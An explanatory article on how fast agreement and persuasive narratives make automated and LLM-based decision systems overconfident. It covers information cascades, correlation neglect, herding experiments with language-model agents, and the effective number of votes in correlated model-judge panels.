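# How fast agreement and persuasive stories make automated decisions overconfident

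## What are consensus acceleration and narrative pressure?

Consensus acceleration and narrative pressure are two effects that can make a decision-maker more confident than the evidence warrants. Consensus acceleration occurs when the members of a group reach agreement faster than independent evidence accumulates. They may copy one another, persuade one another, or work under a procedure that rewards quick agreement. Narrative pressure is the tendency of a coherent or persuasive account to inspire more confidence than the evidence for it supports. Both effects occur in people and in automated systems that run on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Companies now use these systems for approvals, grading and forecasting with little human involvement.

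Suppose an insurer has three models read each claim and pays whenever all three call it genuine. Consensus acceleration would occur if the second and third models saw the first verdict before giving their own, because a unanimous vote might then hold little more information than the first verdict alone. Narrative pressure can occur with a single model, as when it gives a claim a high score because the weather, the route and the damage fit together, though no receipt or photograph supports any of it.

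Consensus acceleration and narrative pressure are best read as descriptive labels for effects that several fields study under other names. Neither is an established technical term, and a search found no founding paper for either. Economists study herding, in which people follow the crowd, and correlation neglect, in which people treat reports that share a source or an error as if they were independent. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) gives two everyday examples of shared sources: newspapers that rely on the same press agency, and friends who have all spoken to the same acquaintance. Psychologists study conformity, in which people change their answers to match their peers, and narrative persuasion, the influence of stories on belief.

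Some of these terms are also used for AI agents, language models that take actions over many steps. Zou (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, lists herding as one possible result when such agents exchange messages. United Nations University's *Invisible handshake* describes an unintended consensus that forms as users pass one AI system's output to the next, creating an illusion of independent validation. The closest match to "consensus acceleration" may be in *Forcing confidence* (2026), which covers human group decisions and calls a decision "artificial" if the group reached consensus regardless of the quality of the evidence.

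Conformity affects an agent's own answer, whereas correlation neglect is a mistake by whoever counts the answers and can happen even when no agent has changed its mind.

### From evidence to action

An automated decision system uses evidence, such as documents, measurements or the reports of other models, to estimate the probability that its answer is right. This estimate is its confidence. The system acts if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise waits for more evidence or passes the case to a person, which researchers call deferral or escalation.

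*LoMASA* (2026), which describes an assistant for preparing sales quotes, follows this pattern. The assistant uses a fast model first, then a slower one, then a human, and its designers set the confidence thresholds to meet a target error rate. In a longer task, the decision has to be made repeatedly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes a controller that must choose, at each step, whether to trust the agent's next action, abstain or hand over to a human.

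How confident a system should be before it acts without human review depends on the costs of mistakes and reviews. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives this threshold for the simplest case. Suppose a wrong action costs *W*, a human review costs a smaller amount *L*, and the system's answer is right with probability *p*. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average and escalating always costs *L*, so acting has the lower expected cost when *p* is above 1 − *L*/*W*. The threshold is 75% if a mistake costs four times as much as a review, and 95% if it costs twenty times as much. The formula assumes the reviewer is never wrong. If the reviewer also makes mistakes, a review is worth less and the threshold should be lower.

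Premature action is acting when waiting for more evidence would have had a lower expected loss. A system's stopping rule, the condition under which it stops gathering evidence and acts, can be more complex than a fixed number, but it still has to guard against premature action.

Even when a person formally makes the final decision, an automated system may already have determined it. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA was itself a fully automated decision, although a bank employee formally granted or refused the loan. The case appears in LINC's *Believing or doubting*, an article published by the French data protection authority.

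### Calibration and overconfidence

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It is overconfident when its stated or implied confidence is higher than the rate at which its answers are correct. A 75% confidence threshold doesn't reliably screen out weak answers if those given with 80% confidence are right only two times in three. The invented figures below compare two systems that each give 100 answers at each of three confidence levels.

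| Confidence | Right answers out of 100, calibrated system | Right answers out of 100, overconfident system |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 55 |
| 80% | 80 | 65 |
| 95% | 95 | 80 |

At the 75% threshold, one mistake costs as much as four reviews. Both systems act on the answers in the 80% row. The calibrated system makes 20 mistakes, which cost as much as 80 reviews, so acting is cheaper than reviewing all 100 answers. The overconfident system makes 35 mistakes, which cost as much as 140 reviews, so it should have sent the whole row to a person. In the 95% row, the overconfident system also makes more mistakes than its confidence implies, but acting is still cheaper. Both systems send the 60% row to a person. Overconfidence therefore leads to the wrong choice when stated confidence is above the threshold and actual accuracy is below it.

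DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju state that any constant upward bias in a system's estimates lowers its effective threshold by the same amount. For example, if a system's estimates are 10 percentage points too high and it is set to act at 75%, it is really acting at 65%.

Calibration describes many answers taken together. One wrong answer at 95% confidence proves little, because even a calibrated system is wrong one time in twenty at that level. Calibration alone also doesn't make a confidence figure useful, because the figure has to separate likely successes from likely failures. The overconfident system in the table is right on 200 of its 300 answers. If it had given every answer 67% confidence, it would have been calibrated, but nobody could have told from its confidence which answers to check. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about any predictor that always gives the average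 success rate in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

### What one more report is worth

Confidence in a claim should rise when supporting evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, determines by how much. Suppose a commuter thinks a bridge is as likely to be closed tomorrow as open, so the odds of closure are 1 to 1. A colleague then says it will be closed. If the colleague would say this 60% of the time when the bridge is going to be closed and 30% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 2. Multiplying the odds by 2 gives 2 to 1, so the commuter's confidence should rise from 50% to 67%.

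Four more colleagues then say the same thing, but all five are repeating what they heard from the same taxi driver. Once the commuter has the first report, the other four would have come whether or not the bridge was going to close. Each of those four therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 67%. If all five colleagues had found out separately, and each report had a ratio of 2, the odds would double five times, to 32 to 1, or about 97%. A commuter who requires 75% before taking the long way round would set off on it if they counted the five reports as independent, but would call the highways office first if they had traced them to the driver.

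Lin and colleagues write the general rule in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. The log odds after a set of votes equal the log odds before them plus the logarithm of each vote's likelihood ratio. The rule holds only if the votes are independent given the truth, meaning that nothing else links them once the truth is fixed, such as a shared source or a shared mistake. Two accurate witnesses can meet this condition and still usually agree, because both are describing the same event, and their agreement is useful evidence. At the extreme, Lin and colleagues note, any number of perfectly correlated votes has the weight of one. Most real groups fall between that and full independence.

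Even when voters are independent, counting votes is enough only if every vote has the same likelihood ratio. A majority of five against four is weak evidence if the four are much better informed.

### Where an automated system gets its confidence

Few automated systems have likelihood ratios to hand. They use a substitute, and it usually comes from one of four places.

The easiest measure to obtain is the model's stated confidence. The developer prompts the model to give a confidence score with its answer, such as 80 out of 100. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this works with any model, since it needs no access to the internals, but that the scores tend to be too high. A developer with access to the internals can use the probabilities that the model computed for each possible answer, as *LoMASA* does.

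Agreement can also come from sampling one model repeatedly. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Self-consistency means sampling one model several times independently and taking the most common answer. The share of samples that match it is used as the confidence, so if 40 of 50 agree, the confidence is 80%. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a paper on models that mark students' work, calls this level of agreement a natural measure of confidence. But the samples all come from the same model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that a model may repeat an answer because every sample relies on the same memorised shortcut or misconception.

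A voting panel is meant to reduce that problem by putting the question to several different models and taking the majority answer, sometimes giving more weight to the more confident models. The hope is that models from different developers will make different mistakes, but their training may overlap, so how much their mistakes differ has to be measured.

The remaining source is a model acting as judge. It reads an answer, usually one written by another model, and grades it or picks it over another answer. According to Ding, this is increasingly the default way companies evaluate AI systems, often with a panel of judges instead of one. A high grade, or agreement among the judges, is then treated as the probability that the answer is right. The judge starts from a finished piece of writing, and a fluent explanation may lead it to favor the answer for reasons unrelated to the facts.

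Some systems add discussion before they count votes. In multi-agent debate, several instances of one or more models first answer a question separately. Each instance then reads the others' answers, often with their reasoning, and revises its own. This repeats for a set number of rounds or until the instances agree, and the system returns the shared or majority answer.

### Where each pressure enters

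Consensus acceleration occurs when agreement grows faster than the independent evidence for it. Fast agreement is not a fault in itself, since five competent models given an easy question will agree at once and be right. The problem mostly arises when the system turns evidence into confidence and counts more independent reports than it has. The agents may have copied one another, as in an information cascade, where each agent follows earlier choices regardless of its own evidence. Or they may have answered separately but shared the same flaw, in which case the error is counting their answers as independent.

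The decision threshold can also cause this problem. If a debate ends as soon as its members agree, the system acts on their agreement regardless of the evidence. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, warn that current systems, which set fixed limits on rounds, risk treating a temporary agreement as final.

Narrative pressure affects the same step from evidence to confidence, but it does so by giving a single account too much weight. Coherence is some evidence that an account is true, since true accounts are usually coherent, but its strength depends on how often false accounts are coherent too. Suppose 90% of true insurance claims and 60% of false ones are coherent. Coherence then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises a 50% probability that a claim is true to only 60%. If every fraudster had help from a skilled writer or a language model,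 the share of false claims that are coherent would approach 90%, the ratio would fall towards 1, and coherence would provide almost no evidence that a claim is true.

Human confidence does not follow this arithmetic closely. Kahneman (2011), in *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, describes confidence as a feeling that depends mostly on how coherent a story is and how easily it comes to mind, even when the evidence is sparse and unreliable. He coined the term "illusion of validity" for his own certainty about officer candidates in the Israeli army, which he still felt after learning repeatedly that his forecasts were barely better than guesses. He also describes how people fail to allow for information they don't have. This affects the start of the chain, because someone whose account already looks complete has little reason to look for more evidence.

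The two pressures can also work together. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (2025) describes an economic model in which conformists choose whichever interpretation of a new signal brings their belief closest to the population's average. In such a group, a story becomes popular partly because of the agreement it seems to justify.

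## How can a group become certain by copying, and do AI agents do it?

Copying can take over a group even when every member reasons correctly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently showed how. In both models, people decide one after another and see what earlier people chose, but not what those people knew. Earlier choices are worth considering because they probably reflect some evidence. But a person who simply follows them reveals no evidence of their own, so later people learn nothing new from that person's choice.

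### How an information cascade starts

Suppose an insurer has several agents check the same claim, which is as likely to be genuine as false. Each agent reads a different document, and each document independently points to the right verdict two times in three. The agents give their verdicts in turn, and each can see the earlier verdicts but not the documents behind them. When the evidence on the two sides is equal, an agent goes with its own document.

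The first agent has only its document to go on, so its verdict reveals what the document showed. A document that points to "genuine" has a likelihood ratio of 2 (two-thirds divided by one-third), so the odds move from 1 to 1 up to 2 to 1 and the agent calls the claim genuine. If the second agent's document also points to "genuine", the odds rise to 4 to 1 and that agent calls the claim genuine too. If it points to "false", the odds return to 1 to 1, and the agent calls the claim false under the rule for ties. In both cases, the second agent's verdict also reveals what its document showed.

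Suppose the first two agents have both called the claim genuine. The third agent then begins at 4 to 1. A document pointing to "false" would lower the odds only to 2 to 1, so the third agent calls the claim genuine whatever its document shows. The fourth agent can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third verdict. It also begins at 4 to 1 and calls the claim genuine, as does every agent after it. This is an information cascade. The odds stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, however many more agents agree.

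The first two documents are both right with probability 4/9 and both misleading with probability 1/9. In the other 4/9 of cases they disagree, the odds return to 1 to 1, and the next two agents start afresh. Right cascades are therefore four times as common as wrong ones, so one cascade in five is wrong. A cascade starts after 3.6 verdicts on average, and fewer than 2% of lines get through ten agents without one.

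If eleven agents had given their verdicts separately, the majority would have been right 88% of the time. With 101 agents, it would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. In a cascade, the later agents all copy earlier verdicts, so their own documents don't affect the group's verdict.

The share of wrong cascades depends on how undecided people break ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues have them toss a coin, so a second agent whose document contradicts the first verdict sometimes repeats it anyway. This makes two matching verdicts weaker evidence, worth odds of 2.5 to 1, and by their formula 29% of cascades are wrong. Banerjee has undecided people follow their own information, and describes his tie-breaking rules as chosen to keep herding to a minimum. The error rate of one in five is therefore the more favorable figure.

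| How often each agent's own evidence is right | Wrong cascades if ties go to own evidence | Wrong cascades if a coin decides ties |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 37% |
| 67% | 20% | 29% |
| 80% | 6% | 14% |
| 90% | 1% | 6% |

A large group with good evidence can still choose badly if the first person to choose has misleading information. Banerjee describes 100 diners choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Before getting any private information, they all think A is slightly more likely to be better, by 51% to 49%. Then 99 of them get information that favors B, but the one whose information favors A chooses first and picks A. The second diner's information cancels out the first's, so the second diner falls back on the initial odds and also picks A. Everyone else does the same, although their combined information makes it practically certain that B is better.

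### Why a rational cascade breaks easily

Agents who understand the process know that a cascade rests on very little evidence. Suppose the insurer shows the whole line one more document, as reliable as the rest, and it points to "false". The odds in favor of the crowd's verdict fall from 4:1 to 2:1. For the next agent whose own document also points to "false", the odds are 1:1, so it follows its own document and breaks the run. The extra document has the same effect after a thousand matching verdicts as after three. An agent can also break the run if its own evidence is right more than 80% of the time, because it should then trust that evidence over the crowd.

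Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain fads, in which a whole population changes its behavior after a small piece of news. In a comparison model where people can see each other's evidence, a wrong consensus doesn't last, because evidence against it keeps adding up even while people follow the majority. For the insurer, this would mean passing the documents down the line along with the verdicts. Banerjee points to another remedy, stopping the first few people from seeing each other's choices. He shows that a group's members might all agree to this before they know their place in the line.

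Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory on people in 1997, using draws that pointed to the correct urn two times in three. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early draws made one possible. Participants only predicted which urn the draws came from, so the result doesn't show whether those who joined a cascade felt 80% sure or completely certain.

### Counting copies as independent evidence

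Suppose ten agents in a row call the claim genuine. An onlooker who doesn't notice the copying would assume ten independent documents, each doubling the odds, and arrive at 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. The correct odds are still 4 to 1, because the last eight agents were copying.

At the 95% threshold, where a mistake costs as much as twenty reviews, the naive onlooker would pay this claim and the careful one would send it to a person. One such claim in five is false, so paying costs as much as four reviews on average. It would also take ten contrary documents to bring the naive onlooker back to even odds, compared with two for the careful one.

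Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's 2010 paper, *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, studies naive agents who assume that every earlier choice reflects only that person's private information. These agents can create a wrong consensus that careful agents would have avoided. The mistake does the most damage where earlier choices reveal a great deal, which is where careful agents do best.

To see why, suppose each agent in the line announces its odds instead of just a verdict. Documents can be of any strength, so any figure could have come from a single document. The second agent correctly combines the first agent's figure with its own document. The third agent should combine its own document with only the second figure, which already includes the first document. A naive third agent uses both figures and so counts the first document twice. The fourth counts it four times and the tenth 256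 times. In the tenth agent's figure, the first document has as much weight as the other nine combined.

Suppose these ten documents all have a likelihood ratio of 2, and the first two are misleading while the other eight are right. A careful tenth agent cancels the two misleading documents against two of the right ones, and the remaining six give odds of 64 to 1 for the right answer. The naive tenth agent gives the first two documents a combined weight of 384 and the other eight a combined weight of 128, so it becomes practically certain of the wrong answer from the same information. Eyster and Rabin show that because naive herders become fully confident even when they are wrong, seeing other people's choices can leave them worse off on average than seeing none.

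This can also happen when agents don't decide one after another. *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions* (2003), by Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel, models people who talk repeatedly across a network and don't account for hearing the same information more than once. In the model, a person's influence on the group depends on both how well connected and how accurate they are. In a team of AI agents, the equivalent would be a coordinator whose first guess reaches every other agent and comes back in each of their reports. If the coordinator counts those reports as confirmation, it is partly counting its own guess.

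Enke and Zimmermann's experiment on correlation neglect shows that many people make this kind of mistake. Participants estimated an unknown number from computer-generated signals. In one condition, they saw the first signal and three reports, each of which averaged that signal with a different new one. If the first signal was 40 and the other three were each 100, a participant would see 40, 70, 70 and 70, which average 62.5. But a participant who works out the hidden signals gets 40, 100, 100 and 100, which average 85.

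Many participants gave the repeated signal too much weight, even though they knew how the reports were produced. Most had the arithmetic skills to correct for the repetition. Drawing their attention to the underlying independent signals improved their estimates considerably, which suggests that the main difficulty was noticing that the reports overlapped.

Confidence can also rise when people merely see each other's answers. Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut, Frank Schweitzer and Dirk Helbing tested this with 144 people in a 2011 study, *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. Participants gave numerical answers to factual questions, answering each question five times. Between rounds, some saw either the average of the other participants' estimates or all of them, while a control group saw neither. Among those who saw others' answers, estimates moved closer together and confidence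 rose, but the group's answers became no more accurate. This is consensus acceleration in people, measured by confidence as well as choices. The study doesn't establish why confidence rose. Participants may have counted agreement as independent evidence, or may just have felt reassured that others gave similar answers.

### AI agents choosing songs

The largest test of copying among AI agents follows an experiment on people. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran Music Lab, an online market of 48 songs by unknown bands. They divided participants among separate "worlds", only some of which showed how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Showing these counts made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict, and an early lead could turn a fairly weak song into a hit.

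In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with 168,480 agents running on 13 language models. Each agent received a persona with an age, a gender, a country and favorite music genres. It looked at the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent took its turn.

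The experiment used 17 separate worlds for each model. In one, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts, which measured each song's appeal to that model. In the other 16, each with 720 agents, the agents could see the counts. Eight of these were "weak influence" worlds that listed the songs in random order, and eight were "strong influence" worlds that listed them by popularity. Since all 16 began with zero recommendations, any difference between worlds in the same condition came from chance and from the agents' responses to earlier choices.

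All 13 models herded. Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each influenced world's recommendations departed from the independent ones. It is the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all the songs, where *p* is a song's share of recommendations in the influenced world and *q* is its share in the independent world, and it is zero if the shares are identical. Averaged across models, divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

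Those multiples overstate how many more choices changed, because divergence grows faster than the shift in shares. For example, two songs might each get half the recommendations if agents chose independently. A shift to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of about 0.02, and a shift to 80% and 20% gives about 0.19. The second shift is three times as large as the first, but its divergence is more than nine times as large.

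Another measure was unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same model and the same influence condition. It was close to zero when agents chose independently and much higher when they saw counts. Under weak influence, all 13 models were less predictable than people. Under strong influence, three of the more capable models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people.

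The early choices mattered a great deal. Hashemi and colleagues compared the choices of the first 30 agents in each world with those of all later agents in it. The correlations below, for strong influence, show how closely the early and later choices matched, and how closely a world's recommendations matched independent judgment. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.

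| Population | Match with independent judgment | Match between the first 30 and later choosers |
|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Average of eight other models | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.118 | 0.998 |

Later agents running Gemma 3 4B, a small model, reproduced almost exactly whatever ranking the first 30 happened to produce. GPT-5 stayed closer to its independent judgment than people did to theirs. Early and late choosers would agree somewhat even without copying, because they share the same tastes, so the gap between the two columns is a clearer sign of copying. That gap is much wider for the models that don't reason at length.

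Human crowds also tended to recover from a bad start. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history in half and checked whether the later choices were closer to independent judgment than the earlier ones. In the human data, they were closer in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation with independent judgment rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. For the models, the correlation sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The agents might have recovered over a longer run, but they usually didn't within 720 turns.

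More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general index of ability and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. This doesn't show that ability itself is the cause, because there were only 13 models and the more capable ones also differed in size and training. Lower divergence also didn't guarantee recovery. Still, the correlation makes the averages a poor guide to newer models, and Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks like this one to decline.

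The comparison with people is rough. People heard the songs, downloaded them and sampled as many as they liked, while the agents read lyrics, made recommendations and had to pick exactly four. In the weak-influence condition, the human participants also saw a grid of songs instead of a list. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick twelve songs, divergence and unpredictability fell, but the main patterns remained. Nobody has run the same task with people and models side by side.

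The experiment also measured the agents' choices but not how sure they were, and a song recommendation can't be checked against a correct answer. Following the counts wasn't clearly a mistake, because at the first step an agent knew only a song's title and popularity. The results show that agents can agree much more than they would if they judged independently. A company would be overconfident if it treated 500 recommendations in such a world as 500 separate opinions.

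### AI agents trading

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) found that language models herd less than financial professionals. The finding holds up, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the models ignored the other traders' decisions even when those decisions contained useful information.

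Hansen and Lee gave four AI models a trading task that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had given to 32 finance professionals in London in a 2009 experiment. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. In the task, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal, white for a high value and blue for a low one, that is right 70% of the time. Traders also see the price and all earlier trades. In each round they say what they would do with each signal, and then one of them trades.

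The experiment had three versions, which differed in how the price responded to trades. In the first, the price immediately reflected everything that earlier trades revealed, so copying them could never be profitable. In the second, the price moved too slowly because the market maker who set it thought there was probably no news about the asset. A trader who noticed several purchases in a row could then profit by buying, regardless of their own signal. In the third, which Cipriani and Guarino had run in 2005 with students instead of professionals, the price never moved. This is the classic cascade, in which traders should join the majority, whether buyers or sellers, once it leads by two.

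| Price | How often following the crowd would have paid for the models | Professionals who followed their own signal | Models that followed their own signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts fully | Never | 46% | 61% |
| Adjusts slowly | 37% of decisions | 51% | 97% |
| Never moves | About a third of decisions | Not tested | Over 99% |

"Followed their own signal" here means buying on white and selling on blue. In the first two versions, the models never followed the crowd against their own signal, and the professionals rarely did. Hansen and Lee's *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026 version) uses a simulation to estimate that the professionals herded in about 5% of decisions in the first version and 6% in the second. Most of the difference between people and models came from other behavior, such as not trading or trading against the crowd.

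The models' written explanations suggest why they didn't herd. In one round, four of the previous six traders had bought, one had sold and one had not traded, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the asset was worth 70 on average with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, so it should buy on white and sell on blue. Those figures are based only on the signal's 70% accuracy. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 96 on average with a white signal and 83 with a blue one, so buying was the profitable choice in both cases.

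The same mistake made some models trade against the crowd. After a series of sales had lowered the price to about 15, two agents bought the asset whichever signal they received. One explained that the asset was worth 30 even with a blue signal, but didn't consider what the earlier sales implied. In the version where the price adjusted fully, such trades made up 9% of the models' decisions.

To see whether the models could learn from the crowd, Hansen and Lee told them when following it would pay. In the slow-price version, herding paid in 82% of decisions, and the models took 47% of decisions that way. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes these agents as leaving most of their opportunities unused, but by these figures they used more than half of these opportunities. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's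 currency, but they also began to make some unprofitable trades in which they ignored their own signal. The test shows that the models could follow such guidance, but not that they could work out for themselves when to follow a crowd.

### Why the two experiments disagree

In a market, a popular asset costs more, which discourages copying, whereas nobody pays more to recommend a popular song. Price can't be the whole explanation, because Hansen and Lee's models ignored the crowd most consistently when the price stayed the same.

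A more likely explanation is that the agents in the two experiments had different information of their own. Each trading agent had a signal with a stated accuracy and a simple way to calculate a value from it. The prompt also asked what the agent would do "if" it received each signal, which drew attention to the signal. The song agents had only a persona and a list of titles, so the most precise information they had was the popularity count. On this reading, the models relied on whichever number was easiest to use, which was their own signal in the trading experiment and the popularity count in the song experiment.

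Llama 3 70B doesn't fit this account neatly. In the slow-price version, it used the simple sum in only 4% of its explanations and mentioned market trends in 31%, yet it followed its own signal every time. Hansen and Lee caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. A direct test, which neither experiment ran, would give song agents a numerical quality score of known accuracy, or give traders a vague description instead of the 70% signal. The two experiments also used different models, and the trading groups had eight members while the song worlds had 720.

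The models' independence seems to have depended on the wording of the trading task. When Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, the share of decisions that followed the private signal fell from 97% to 51% in the slow-price version. A quarter of decisions were outright errors, all of them by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama 3 70B began to follow the crowd. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four, behaved much the same with either coloring.

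*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, compares the Hansen and Lee result with *Fin-Bias*, a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts. An analyst's rating, like a popularity count, is a ready-made conclusion, so the copying fits the idea that models rely on whatever is easiest to use. According to the survey, nobody has tested which behavior dominates in live markets.

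Results from one model may also be a poor guide to how a mixed group behaves. *Machine Spirits* (2026) ran a laboratory asset market with a wide range of language models and found that they behaved very differently from one another. It suggests that AI traders seemed to calm markets in earlier experiments partly because the agents were so similar. Hansen and Lee averaged results over four models, but each of their markets contained only one model, as did each of the song worlds.

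For automated decision systems, the agents' confidence still needs to be measured. The traders ignored earlier choices, which wastes evidence but doesn't count any of it twice. The song agents followed earlier choices, but they could have done so while only 80% sure. To tell a rational cascade from a naive herd, an experiment could ask each agent in the line for a probability, which should level off after the first few matching choices in a rational cascade but keep climbing in a naive herd.

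## How much is agreement worth when models answer separately?

An insurer can rule out cascades by having each model judge a claim before seeing the others' verdicts. But the models can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same documents and probably learned from much of the same text. Their agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is right the more often they make the same mistakes.

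### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, first published the mathematical case for panels in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter has the same probability *p*, above one half, of being right, and the voters' errors are independent. The majority is then right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. With three voters, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, the chance that at least two are right.

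Suppose the insurer's three models each judge 70% of claims correctly and are equally accurate on genuine and false claims. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. All three are right on 34.3% of claims and all three are wrong on 2.7%, so a unanimous verdict is right about 93% of the time. If the models instead always make the same mistakes, every verdict is unanimous and only 70% are right. The insurer can't tell from a unanimous vote on a single claim whether the models' errors are independent or shared. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong.

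Real panels fall between these extremes, and some are close to the worse one. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes three trading signals from language models, each right about 60% of the time, whose errors had a correlation of 0.96. If the signals had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 64.9% of the time. It was actually right 59.9% of the time, no better than one signal alone.

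The theorem's most famous conclusion, that a huge group is practically infallible, also depends on every voter being better than chance on every kind of question. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this conclusion an artifact of unjustified premises, but they defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable. Suppose 90% of the insurer's claims are ordinary, and each model judges them correctly 85% of the time. The other 10% are skilled forgeries, which each model catches only 30% of the time. A very large panel would get almost every ordinary claim right and almost every forgery wrong, so its accuracy would level off at 90%. Adding models would only increase the number of votes by which the wrong answer wins on forgeries.

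*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that shared causes of error limit how accurate majority voting can become only if they can push accuracy across the whole panel below one half. Otherwise, correlation slows the improvement from adding models but doesn't stop it.

### The effective number of votes

Statisticians measure the overlap between two judges' errors with a correlation, φ (phi). It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

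*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household or town tend to give similar answers. When judges tend to be wrong on the same items, the share who are wrong varies more from item to item. The formula gives the number of independent judges for which that share would vary by the same amount.

Nine judges with φ = 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation moves this number toward 1/φ, or 2.56, but never above it.

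| Judges | Effective votes, φ = 0.1 | Effective votes, φ = 0.391 | Effective votes, φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 21 | 7.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

This number measures how redundant a panel is, not how accurate it is, so two panels worth 2.2 votes each can differ widely in how often they are right.

### Nine judges worth two votes

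The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two of the three main datasets, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the third, they chose between two hypotheses. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset. 100 people had labeled each item, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

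| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The panel barely matched its best member on MNLI and did worse on the other two. This comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because a company would need labeled examples to identify the best member in advance. The panel's shortfall against independent voting doesn't depend on identifying the best member.

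Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. The nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 90.9% of those answers were right. Kohli calculates that nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those items, they all chose the same wrong label.

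Some of these errors are defensible readings, since an average of 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer on the 51 items. But ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

For comparison, Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. This estimate favors people partly because it uses ten labels per item, drawn from the pooled annotations, against nine for the models. More importantly, the human majority defines the right answer, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct.

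### Separating hard items from shared mistakes

Judges' errors can be correlated because some items are hard. If every judge is right 95% of the time on easy items and 55% of the time on hard ones, their errors will be concentrated on the hard items even if they are otherwise independent. A majority vote would still help.

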